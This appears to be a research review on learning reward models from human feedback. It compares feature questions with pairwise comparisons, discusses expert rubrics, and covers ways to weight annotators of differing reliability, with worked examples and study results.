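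Peng and colleagues found that their method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone did from the same number of pairs, and that its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also worked when real people wrote descriptions of their flight preferences and GPT-4 translated these into a list of relevant features.

They then tested it with 36 crowd workers, 12 for each type of question, and again it learned more accurately. The researchers had given these workers the weights and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so the study shows that people can pass on weights they are given. It doesn't show that people can report their own weights.

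The extra questions may not be a great burden. People who compared every feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms. But people who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions showed neither effect, even though they had more to do. With 12 people in each group, these differences may come from who happened to be in each group.

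### Whether reasons add anything

Feature answers can look more useful than they are if the baseline is a poorly trained reward model. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot driving around obstacles. For each comparison, the annotator also selected reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons.

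The researchers also tried a change that required no extra answers from anyone. They penalised the reward model for giving very large rewards or rewards that jumped from one moment to the next. The robot's success rates, at two settings of how much the learned reward counted in training, were:

| Training | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 67% | 65% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73% | 68% |
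| Comparisons and penalty | 75% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 73% |

In a blind comparison of the robots' routes, three people also liked the routes from the penalty alone about as much as those from all three combined. With so few runs, the order of the middle rows is uncertain. But both reasons and a simple penalty clearly improved on comparisons alone, so a fair test of feature questions needs a well-trained comparison model as its baseline.

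### Naming the feature before the comparison

The system can also name a feature itself and then ask for a comparison. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to other people. The system estimates which features the person neglected and discards what it had learned about those features, so that its next questions concentrate on them. It also tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it.

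The comparison model then gives each feature its own beta:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sum over all features f of betaf · wf · df)))

Here df is A's value on feature f minus B's. A beta of zero means the person ignores the feature, so beta works like the noticing switch described earlier. The system sets beta to zero for every feature it hasn't asked the person to focus on.

In a study with 12 people, each making ten comparisons per task, both changes improved the learned reward, and they helped more together than separately. Naming the feature also made the questions easier and lowered the reported workload. But the researchers specified which feature the demonstrations had neglected. In their simulations, where the system had to infer this, it sometimes discarded correct information about a feature that the person had taught well.

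Some participants didn't want to judge one feature in isolation. One said they "liked balancing" the features, which would break the model's assumption that people consider only the feature they are asked about. Suppose someone gives distance from people a weight of 0.5 and distance from the laptop a weight of 0.8. Movement A stays 1 unit further from people than movement B does, and B stays 1 unit further from the laptop than A does. Someone who balances the two features will tend to choose B. If the system assumes that they ignored the laptop, it will infer that they want the coffee closer to people.

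### Features that are missing or hard to name

Every method so far starts from a list of features. If the real reason for a choice isn't on the list, a person who has to pick a feature will pick the closest one. A physician who prefers an answer because it asks about other medicines might choose "completeness", and the reward model would then score any answer that covers many topics higher.

Basu and colleagues let people answer "I don't know" to feature questions. In a simulation with one set of true weights, skipping uncertain questions this way raised the final probability the system assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. That probability fell to 0.23 when the system also tried to predict which questions people would skip. The researchers suspect that this prediction interacted badly with their rule for choosing questions.

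People can also add a feature by demonstrating it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person provides a feature trace, a path from a situation where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to a laptop, someone could move a robot's arm from directly above the laptop to the far end of the table. The system learns a measure that falls along the path. This could suit tacit knowledge, because the person doesn't have to describe the feature. But as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, traces teach only the feature, so the system still needs other feedback to learn how much the feature matters.

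A complete list of features doesn't help if people don't understand it. In Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, 18 people taught a robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink, and answered its questions. Thirteen ranked its feature questions as the smartest, but only five found them the easiest to answer. Ten found it easiest when the robot made a movement and asked whether it was right. A few people didn't understand a feature question until the experimenter repeated it, and one couldn't answer yes or no about pouring from different heights because "it depended". The researchers had scripted the questions and the robot didn't learn from the answers, so the study shows only how people reacted to the questions.

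Showing a feature may make it easier to ask about. In another experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 12 people learned tasks from videos and could ask an experimenter anything. About 82% of their questions were about features, and they often used gestures or objects to clarify what they meant. One participant held a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered.

Reward models for language present a harder problem because most of the features their neural networks compute have no names. If an annotator says clarity decided the choice, a developer can't simply look up the weight on clarity.

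### Features that occur together

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, do without named features by turning a person's reason for a choice into numbers. A language model converts a sentence such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space the reward model uses to represent movements. The system divides each movement's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training then pushes the first part to explain the person's choice and the remainder to be equal for both movements.

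They used this to separate features that always occur together. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red, so a reward model could predict every choice from colour alone. As in the two-feature example, the comparisons couldn't show whether size or colour mattered.

The researchers then swapped the colours. A model trained on comparisons from two tasks scored the correct movement higher in 60% of the new picking pairs, and adding reasons raised this to 82%. An adaptation of the method by Peng and colleagues reached 62%. With reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons, the model reached 78%. With four training tasks, adding reasons raised accuracy from 71% to 77% on picking but lowered it from 91% to 86% on pulling.

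A program generated all the reasons, and they were always true. A real annotator, much like the shoppers in the stocking study, might say that size mattered when they were actually drawn to the colour. If the larger cube is red in every pair, nothing in the data would contradict this annotator, and the system would learn the wrong preference with more confidence than it would from comparisons alone.

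### Answers that are noisier than expected

Basu and colleagues also tested what happens when people name features less reliably than the system assumes. They kept the assumed beta at 2.5 and varied the simulated passengers' real beta from zero (pure guessing) upwards. With pure guessing, the system did about as well as with comparisons alone, and it improved as the answers became more reliable. But the simulated passengers made no mistakes in their comparisons, which probably helped correct the bad feature answers.

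Without that correction, random answers can produce false confidence. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose a person chooses feature 1 or feature 2 by tossing a coin, while the system still assumes a beta of 2.5. After nine answers, the system has about a one-in-four chance of giving the wrong set of weights a probability of roughly 99% or more.

A consistent mistake does even more damage. If the true weights are (0.2, 0.8) but the person always names feature 1, perhaps because it is easier to put into words, five answers raise the learner's belief in the wrong weights above 99.9%. Asking more questions makes this worse, as it does with novices who share a preference for polish.

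A developer can detect this kind of mistake by including pairs in which one option is better on feature 1 and the other is better on feature 2. Someone who says feature 1 matters most should usually choose the first option. If they keep choosing the second, their choices contradict their stated reasons, and the developer shouldn't simply multiply the likelihoods of the two.

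## Whether feature questions capture expert knowledge better than comparisons

A physician with an hour to give feedback could spend it comparing a model's answers or responding to questions about features. If physicians know which cues matter and can name them, a reward model should learn more from an hour of feature questions, since one response can replace many comparisons. If much of their knowledge is tacit, they will leave out important cues or name the wrong ones, and comparisons should work better.

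Both predictions could be partly right, because feature questions require different kinds of knowledge. A physician may know that a dangerous dose makes an answer worse without knowing how many confusing sentences would be equally bad.

The result also depends on what counts as capturing an expert's knowledge. Some researchers check a learned model against outcomes, such as how long patients lived, while others check it against the experts' own judgments. Those judgments include mistakes and inconsistencies, so a list of stated criteria could match them poorly and still be a better guide to quality.

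### Directions without weights

Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing which variables to look at and knowing whether each one helps or hurts, but bad at combining them. In one study behind this view, by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

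A reward model trained on the doctors' overall ratings would have learned almost nothing about survival, even though the doctors had seen the signs that predicted it. The study therefore supports asking experts what they see in a case. It doesn't show that they could have said how much weight to give each sign, because the regression took its weights from the survival data.

Dawes and Corrigan looked more closely at how much the weights matter. They took five earlier studies and compared people's predictions with formulas that used the same cues. One formula was a model of each judge, as in bootstrapping. Another had weights of random size, although Dawes and Corrigan set the direction of each cue beforehand. A third gave every cue the same weight. The correlations with the outcomes were:

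| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

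Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five studies, and random weights did about as well as those models. Knowing only the directions was therefore at least as useful as having weights inferred from people's judgments. This favors direction questions, because a model of a judge is the closest thing in the table to a reward model. However, the researchers, not the judges, chose the directions, and many of the judges were students.

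The sizes of the weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. If the cues are unrelated and on the same scale, the correlation between a sum with weights w and a sum with weights v is

correlation = (w · v) / (|w| · |v|)

where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the right weights are (1, 2). Someone who reverses them and uses (2, 1) still gets a correlation of 4/5, or 0.80, and equal weights get 0.95. But someone who has the right sizes and gets the direction of the second cue wrong, with weights (1, −2), gets −0.60.

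Equal weights work less well when cues conflict. The expert in an earlier example gave correctness a weight of 2 and polish a weight of 0.5. If correctness and polish are unrelated, equal weights have a correlation of 0.86 with this expert's rewards. If correctness and polish have a correlation of −0.8, so that correct answers are usually plain, the correlation with the expert's rewards falls to 0.49. When a correct, plain answer competes with a wrong, polished one, equal weights give both the same score. Training on equal weights would push a system toward whichever feature it could raise more easily, so a developer needs to know that correctness matters more.

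Dawes notes that a regression may need 15 or 20 cases for each cue before the weights it estimates predict new cases better than equal weights do.

### Asking cancer specialists about genes

Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, had far fewer cases than that. They wanted to predict how strongly cancer cells from 51 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would respond to each of 12 drugs. They had 3,032 genetic features for each patient, about 60 times as many features as patients.

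Two specialists, a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate, filled in a form about 168 of the features. For each group of drugs, they could mark a feature as relevant or irrelevant and say whether it made the cells more or less sensitive. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

The prediction model was linear, and it gave each weight some chance of being exactly zero. An answer from an expert changed that chance. The researchers initially assumed that experts would be right nine times out of ten and that about one feature in three would matter. If an expert calls a feature relevant, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it matters from 0.33 to

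(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3) = 0.82

The measurements from the patients' cells also affect this probability, so strong data can overrule a mistaken expert.

The senior researcher's answers lowered the average squared error by 8%, from 0.93 to 0.86, and improved the predictions for all 12 drugs. The doctoral candidate's answers lowered it only to 0.92. Predicting the average response for every patient gives an error of 1.06, so the model explained about 12% of the variation without either person's answers, 19% with the senior researcher's, and 13% with the doctoral candidate's.

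This is good evidence that real experts' answers about features can improve predictions when data are scarce. It also suggests that feature questions draw more useful answers from people with more expertise, but there was only one person at each level, so the difference may have little to do with seniority. Both specialists had also seen the data before. They were supposed to answer from general knowledge but may have remembered some of the patterns.

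The study tested feature answers against having no expert input, but not against comparisons. Comparisons probably wouldn't have worked, because a specialist would have had to look at two patients' lists of mutations and say whose cells would respond better to a drug. Feature questions may be the only practical kind when each case has thousands of features and experts don't judge such cases as a whole.

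The form covered 2,016 combinations of features and drugs, a lot for anyone to answer, so Sundin and colleagues replayed the answers in different orders. When the system always chose the question whose answer it expected to change the predictions most, it needed 496 answers to reach half of the total benefit of the senior researcher's feedback. Random order took 1,139 on average. Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2018), in *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge*, report that choosing questions this way cut the expert's workload to about 11% of a baseline.

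*Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for health* (Martinelli, 2023) presents another test from the 2018 study, which separated the effect of relevance answers from that of direction answers. The model predicted levels of cholesterol and other fats in the blood from people's genes. Without feature answers, it put two people in the right order 54.0% of the time. Relevance answers raised this to 55.6%, and adding directions raised it to 55.8%. The answers came from a much larger genetic study instead of a person, so the test measured how much accurate answers help, but not whether an expert could give them.

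### When stated rules do worse

In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for a program that diagnosed soybean diseases. A plant pathologist stated one set, and a learning algorithm derived the other from a few hundred diagnosed cases. On new cases, the learned rules ranked the right disease first more than 97% of the time, compared with about 72% for the expert's rules.

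The algorithm learned from the correct diagnoses, so this didn't compare an expert's rules with an expert's votes. People had also already chosen about 35 properties to record, such as the month and the condition of the leaves, so the algorithm didn't have to discover the cues. The result is compatible with Dawes's view that experts know what to look at but are worse at combining that information.

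*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) compares the criteria medicinal chemists said they used with the choices they made. Nineteen chemists reviewed about 4,000 chemical fragments, small molecules that can be starting points for drugs. They picked the ones they would be willing to develop and reported which properties they had considered. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict each chemist's picks from up to 14 kinds of property.

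The chemists reported about eight properties each, but the classifiers needed only about two to predict their picks. Kutchukian and colleagues found no systematic relation between the reported properties and the predictive ones. One chemist's picks depended mainly on fragment size, which the chemist hadn't mentioned.

The chemists may have understood their choices better than these figures suggest, because a classifier can leave out a property that a chemist used if another property carries the same information. But that doesn't easily explain how someone could overlook size, and two different kinds of classifier usually agreed on which properties mattered.

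The chemists were better at describing how strict they had been. Those who said they had chosen only the best fragments picked 13% on average, while those who said they had excluded only the worst picked 61%.

Relevance questions would also have hidden some of the chemists' disagreements, because two chemists could both truthfully say that rings matter while preferring different arrangements. The arrangement of rings in a fragment was the best single predictor for eight of the chemists. One chemist favoured fragments with one or two separate rings, while another rejected those and favoured certain structures with three fused rings.

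### Adding nine experts' criteria to a model

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tested whether an expert's stated criteria help an AI model imitate that expert. Nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness, and later described how they assign scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues then adapted a language model to each expert through model editing, which makes small, targeted changes inside a trained model. Some edits used only the expert's professional background, and others added the stated criteria.

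With the criteria added, the model exactly matched a smaller share of scores for seven of the nine experts, a larger share for one, and the same share for the other. The average share fell from about 29% to 26%, and to about 24% when the researchers also added the experts' explanations of some example scores.

Most of the declines were small. One expert's match fell by 0.8 percentage points, equivalent to one changed prediction out of 124. Nearly half of the net decline came from another expert, whose match dropped from 32% to 18%. If the criteria had no effect, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time.

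The experts may have left out tacit criteria, as Lin and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't separate this from other explanations. The model was a small one from 2024, with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have made better use of the same criteria. The researchers tried only one editing method. The experts also gave their criteria after scoring, so some may have described standards they hadn't applied.

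Matching an expert's scores exactly was also hard, even for the expert. When experts rescored some of the proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, although none had moved by more than one point. A model that matched 29% of an expert's scores was therefore not far below the experts' own rate.

Lin and colleagues got an average match of 33% by fine-tuning the model on scores each expert gave. This is some evidence for learning from judgments instead of descriptions. But the two approaches used different training methods, and the experts gave scores rather than comparisons.

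### Learning from chemists' choices

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, used only comparisons. They showed 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis pairs of molecules and asked which one they would follow up early in the search for a drug. They deliberately kept the question vague so the chemists would answer quickly and from intuition. Comparisons also suit chemists who differ in strictness, because even those who would accept or reject both molecules have to pick one.

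The researchers first ran two trial rounds in which several chemists judged the same pairs of molecules. Agreement between chemists, measured by kappa, was 0.40 in one round and 0.32 in the other. When chemists saw a pair again, their agreement with their own earlier choices was 0.60 and 0.59. The researchers then collected more than 5,000 choices over several months and trained a neural network to score each molecule, using the Bradley-Terry rule.

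After 1,000 choices, the network's predictions scored about 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After 5,000, they scored above 0.74 and were still improving. Disagreement among the chemists limits how high the score can go. A kappa of 0.32 to 0.40 means two chemists picked the same molecule about two-thirds of the time. If every pair were equally contested, a network that always predicted the majority's choice would score only about 0.8.

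The learned scores correlated at no more than about 0.4 with any standard chemical measure. Choung and colleagues conclude that the choices contained knowledge that existing formulas don't capture. They also looked at molecules that had passed Novartis's written filters but got poor scores from the network. They thought the problem was often something general, such as complexity or the way features were spread across the molecule, which would be hard to write as a rule.

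This is consistent with chemists having tacit knowledge, but it doesn't prove that they do. Several standard measures combined might have reproduced much more of the score than any single one did. The researchers also didn't ask these chemists for their criteria, so some chemists might have been able to explain what the filters missed.

The study also did not test whether the preferred molecules make better drugs. The score separated approved drugs from molecules a computer had generated by combining atoms, but the drugs were also larger, which may account for much of the difference.

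Choung and colleagues also used the score to guide a program that designs new molecules. They found it useful to stop optimising when the scores reached the edge of the range in the original data, because the program otherwise produced strange or chemically invalid molecules. Every pair the chemists compared came from a database of real compounds, so they never voted against an impossible molecule, though any of them could have stated directly that a molecule must be chemically possible.

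### Rubrics as rewards

Expert-written rubrics are the present large-scale form of feature feedback. A rubric lists criteria and gives each one points, which are negative for things an answer shouldn't do. A grader, usually another AI model, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = points for the criteria met / total positive points available

For a patient with a cold, a physician might give 5 points for advising rest and fluids, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −6 for prescribing antibiotics. An answer that advises only rest and fluids gets 5 of the 8 possible points, or 0.63. One that also prescribes antibiotics gets (5 − 6)/8, or −0.13. Reinforcement learning can use these numbers the same way it uses scores from a reward model.

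A rubric is a linear reward in which an expert states the weights. Because the expert can write separate criteria for each question, a rubric can handle cues that matter only in certain situations, such as whether a drug is dangerous for children. But the grader gives no credit or penalty for anything the expert forgot to list. If a physician doesn't think of drug interactions, an answer that recommends a dangerous combination can get full marks.

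In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. Physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a given criterion, so splitting a judgment into criteria evidently doesn't remove disagreement among experts. The AI grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubric scores to train a language model, which did better on *HealthBench* than a model trained on an AI judge's overall rating of each answer. However, AI models wrote the rubrics, and the baseline was an AI judge's ratings rather than a reward model trained on physicians' comparisons. The result supports breaking a judgment into parts, but it doesn't show whether physicians should write criteria or compare answers.

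Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, tested separately what criteria and weights contribute. They had an AI judge grade AI-written literature reviews in several ways, and compared the resulting rankings of AI systems with rankings by seven computer scientists. For the outlines of the reviews, the share of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order was:

| Grading method | Agreement with experts |
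|---|---|
| One overall score | 43.9% |
| A prompt tailored to the field | 75.0% |
| General criteria, equal weights | 77.3% |
| Rubric for the field, equal weights | 80.2% |
| Rubric for the field, fitted weights | 81.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from telling the judge what to look for. Fitting the weights to comparisons added less than one percentage point, which is consistent with Dawes's work. But an AI model produced both the comparisons and the rubrics, so the experts in this study supplied neither the criteria nor the weights. The overall score was also a very weak baseline, because it agreed with the experts less often than chance.

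When Guo and colleagues asked experts which of three rubrics best suited the work, the experts chose the one for their own field 85.3% of the time, so the rubrics seem to have captured something that experts recognise. This suggests that AI-written rubrics could help avoid part of the problem of tacit knowledge, because an expert who can't list every criterion may still recognise a good one.

With fitted weights, the method also agreed with 22 experts in nine other fields on 83.2% of pairs. But agreement was much weaker for the content of the reviews than for their outlines. Criteria for a good outline, such as covering the main topics in a sensible order, are easier to list than criteria for explaining a subject well over several thousand words. The experts also agreed less with each other about the content.

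### Cues from questions, weights from comparisons

The evidence supports asking experts which cues matter and in which direction. There is much less support for asking them how large the weights should be, or for trusting that their list of cues is complete. Comparisons can provide the weights and reveal some of the missing cues, so it is usually better to use both feature questions and comparisons.

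Suppose a physician names ten features and says whether each one makes an answer better or worse. Ten weights have 1,024 possible combinations of positive and negative signs, and the physician's answers leave only one. The developer then fits a Bradley-Terry model with those signs to the physician's comparisons, which are needed only to determine the sizes of the weights. Guo and colleagues similarly required every fitted weight to be zero or positive.

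A strict requirement is risky if the physician is wrong about a direction. If they say that length helps and it hurts, the model can do no better than give length a weight of zero. It is safer to treat the answer as evidence, as Sundin and colleagues do. If experts are right 90% of the time, the physician's answer makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the stated direction. If the comparisons are 20 times as probable under the opposite direction, the odds become 9 to 20, and the probability that the physician was right falls to 31%.

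A developer using this design should choose pairs in which the named features conflict, such as a complete answer that is hard to read and a less complete one that is easy to read. For pairs without a conflict, the directions already determine which option is better. These comparisons can also reveal differences like the one between the two chemists who both cared about rings but wanted opposite things.

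A developer could also look for missing cues by training an ordinary neural reward model on the comparisons and testing it against the feature-based model on new ones. If the neural model predicts the experts' choices much better, those choices probably depend on something that isn't on the list, or on a combination of listed features. The developer can show experts the pairs on which the two models disagree most and ask what separates the answers. The experts will want to add some of the cues they find, but they may think others, such as polish, shouldn't count, so the developer shouldn't add every cue that predicts their choices.

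Dawes describes a public dispute that Hammond and Adelman helped settle by dividing up the judgment in a related way. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents said the bullets would cause far worse injuries. Both sides were arguing about particular bullets, and ballistics experts were in effect being asked to settle a policy question.

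Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which properties of a bullet mattered, and they named its ability to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these properties. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the properties equally. The bullet that scored highest under this formula was more effective and less likely to injure than the one in use, and the city adopted it.

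The weights mattered less than one would expect from the argument. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight. An AI system that can write many variations on an answer can trade one quality for another in many more ways, so comparisons are more likely to be worth the effort there.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

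None of these studies asked experts and novices both kinds of question about the same cases. Sundin and colleagues included two levels of expertise but asked only feature questions, and Choung and colleagues asked only for comparisons. Kutchukian and colleagues collected stated criteria and choices from the same experts, but had no novices or outcome data. No published study seems to have combined two levels of expertise, both kinds of question, and outcome data.

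A suitable experiment would randomly assign experts and novices to answer either feature questions or comparisons for the same amount of time. The researchers would train a reward model on each person's answers and test it on new cases with verified answers. The key result would be

interaction = (Ef − Ec) − (Nf − Nc)

where E and N are the average accuracy of the models trained on experts and novices, f stands for feature questions and c for comparisons.

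Suppose feature questions give 80% accuracy for experts and comparisons give 72%, while novices get 60% either way. This 8-point interaction would mean that feature questions bring out knowledge that experts have and novices lack. If feature questions also raised novices from 60% to 68%, the interaction would be zero. Feature questions would then be better for everyone, perhaps because the researchers' list of features told people what to look for.

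For that reason, half of the people answering feature questions should get a list of features, and the other half should name features themselves. Experts who do well only with a list can recognise the cues but can't readily name them. Another group should answer both kinds of question in the same total time, with the comparisons first, since giving reasons can change people's judgments. The comparison models also need proper regularisation, such as the penalty on very large rewards that helped the simulated robot.

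The test cases should include many in which surface cues point to the wrong answer. Researchers should also measure how well each reward model predicts the person's own choices on new pairs. If the model built from comparisons predicts those choices better, but the model built from feature questions has higher verified accuracy, then the experts' stated criteria are better than their choices. Researchers should also optimise an AI system against each reward model and have other experts check its output.

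The main obstacle to testing this is probably recruiting enough experts. If the accuracy of models trained on different people's answers has a standard deviation of 8 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction requires about 80 people in each of the four basic groups, or 160 experts. Having each person answer both kinds of question about different cases would reduce that number, but answering one kind could affect how they answer the other. Physics would be a relatively easy place to start, because researchers can check the solutions and universities have plenty of both experts and beginners.

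## Combining feedback from experts and novices

Few people can judge specialised work well, and each judgment can take them a long time, so an experiment with 160 experts would be hard to staff. A reward model usually needs far more judgments than such an experiment would collect. Ye and Benton (2026) add in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* that AI models produce outputs much faster than people can check them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, reports that it was hard to find people who could judge answers to college-level questions in 30 subjects. For *OSReward* (2026), which tests models that grade computer-using AI agents, six graduate students and three experienced researchers spent about 800 hours on the judgments.

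A developer therefore usually has a few experts and many novices, and can combine them in several ways:

| Method | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count every vote equally | Only the votes | A mistake that most novices share will win |
| Weight votes by estimated reliability | A record of who cast each vote | Agreement can pass for reliability |
| Send selected questions to selected people | Some idea of who knows what | Experts may never see the cases that mislead novices |
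| Train the novices | Checked answers to teach from | Short training can't replace years of study |

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Reliability weighting gives each annotator s their own beta in the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(s picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta_s · (rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are the rewards of the two options. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the betas and the rewards together, without any checked answers. In their model, beta is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for someone who clicks at random, and −1 for someone who tends to pick the worse option. After starting with a rough guess, the algorithm repeats two steps:

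1. Keep the rewards fixed, and estimate each annotator's beta from how often they pick the option with the higher reward.
2. Keep the betas fixed, and estimate the rewards again, giving more influence to annotators whose betas are further from zero.

Suppose an annotator has judged ten pairs, each with a current reward gap of 2. If they picked the higher-scoring option eight times, their beta is ln(8/2) / 2, or about 0.69. If they picked it five times, their beta is 0 and their votes have no effect on the next set of rewards. If they picked it twice, their beta is −0.69, and the algorithm counts their votes in reverse.

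On real data, this helped only a little. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two people was older. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and the new method 79.21%. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%, though an older reliability model, Crowd-BT, reached 70.02%. The gain on ages may have been small because the people who collected that dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the workers, the ordinary model became much less accurate, while theirs lost little accuracy.

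Their method gives a score to each face or passage in the data, so it can't score a new one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply a similar idea while training a language model, which can. Their annotators choose a label from a fixed list of K labels instead of comparing two answers, and the formula is

P(label) = q · (model's probability for that label) + (1 − q) / K

Here q is the annotator's reliability, which ranges from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (labels that follow the model's predictions). Training adjusts q and the language model at the same time.

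On three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, this method beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. With one label for each Wikipedia comment, for example, it raised accuracy at detecting personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%. The researchers had combined the 150 most accurate and the 150 least accurate workers, so a typical pool would probably gain less. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, the method made almost no difference.

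*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a positive or negative trust score for each annotator while training a neural reward model for simulated robots. In one task, three of the four simulated annotators were reliable and the fourth preferred the worse movement. The method learned to reverse the fourth annotator's votes. A robot arm trained with the trust scores succeeded about 85% of the time, while one trained on equally weighted votes hardly ever did.

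### When the majority is wrong

The trust method learned the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one opposed, but in none of 200 runs with one reliable annotator and three opposed. Training starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything, so the first update is in effect a majority vote. If the majority is wrong, the method learns to trust the opposed annotators and reverse the reliable annotator's feedback. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes an older method that trusts annotators according to how often they agree with the majority, and that method has the same weakness.

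Annotators who click at random do much less harm than opposed annotators. In runs with ten simulated annotators, the result depended mainly on whether reliable annotators outnumbered opposed ones, regardless of how many others were guessing.

Novices who overvalue polish are harder to detect than opposed annotators, because they are often right. Take one expert with weights of 2 for correctness and 0.5 for polish, and four novices with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, as in the earlier pool where experts supplied one label in five. They all judge many pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. In half of the pairs the correct answer is the polished one, and in the other half it is the plain one. They choose the correct answer this often:

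| | Correct answer is polished | Correct answer is plain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 92% | 82% |
| Each novice | 88% | 27% |
| All votes, counted equally | 89% | 38% |

With equal weighting, the reward model scores a polished wrong answer 0.49 above a plain correct one. Suppose the developer instead estimates each person's reliability, beta, with the novices' beta set to 1 to fix the scale. The best fit gives the expert a beta of only 0.60, because the expert often disagrees with the four novices. The wrong answer's lead then grows to 0.70, so estimating reliability makes the reward model worse than weighting everyone equally.

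If the expert and the novices judged only pairs where the correct answer is plain, the expert's beta would be −1.5, and the algorithm would count the expert's votes for the correct answer as votes against it. Reversing the expert's votes fits the data perfectly, but so does reversing the novices' votes, so we can't tell from the votes alone who is right.

An AI model's existing knowledge can sometimes prevent this. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators answering two-option questions about everyday physics, two of whom were wrong 90% of the time. Their method, which estimates each annotator's reliability, still reached 65.7% accuracy, close to the 67.7% from training on correct labels. Training on all the labels equally gave 46.3%. The language model probably knew enough beforehand to agree with the reliable annotator early on. But this protection is fragile, because accuracy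 fell to about 41% when the researchers made the reliability estimates adjust more slowly. It would also help little if the model already shared the novices' preference for polish.

### Using checked answers to break the tie

The developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the votes. Suppose they check the answers in 20 pairs where the wrong answer is the polished one. The expert will typically have chosen correctly in about 16 of these, and each novice in about five. The developer can then set the novices' beta to zero for such pairs and rely on the expert's votes, which gives the correct answer a lead of 1.5.

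On these pairs, ignoring the novices is safer than giving them a negative beta, which would in principle let the developer learn from their mistakes. The novices share a habit, so reversing all four votes would count much the same evidence four times.

The developer also has to choose the right pairs to check. If the polished answer had been correct in all 20, the expert and each novice would have got about 18 right, so the check would not have distinguished them. Many crowdsourcing platforms test workers on questions with known answers, but easy questions mostly catch people who aren't trying. For instance, the test questions in the dataset about ages used pairs of people with a large age difference, so someone who judged age by a misleading cue, such as grey hair, could still pass.

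When nobody can verify the answers, the developer can use labels from a known expert instead. The developer keeps the expert's beta positive, then estimates the novices' betas from how often the novices agree with the expert on each kind of pair. This assumes that the expert is better than the novices, which a credential alone doesn't establish. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside evidence to determine which side is right, but leave this to future work.

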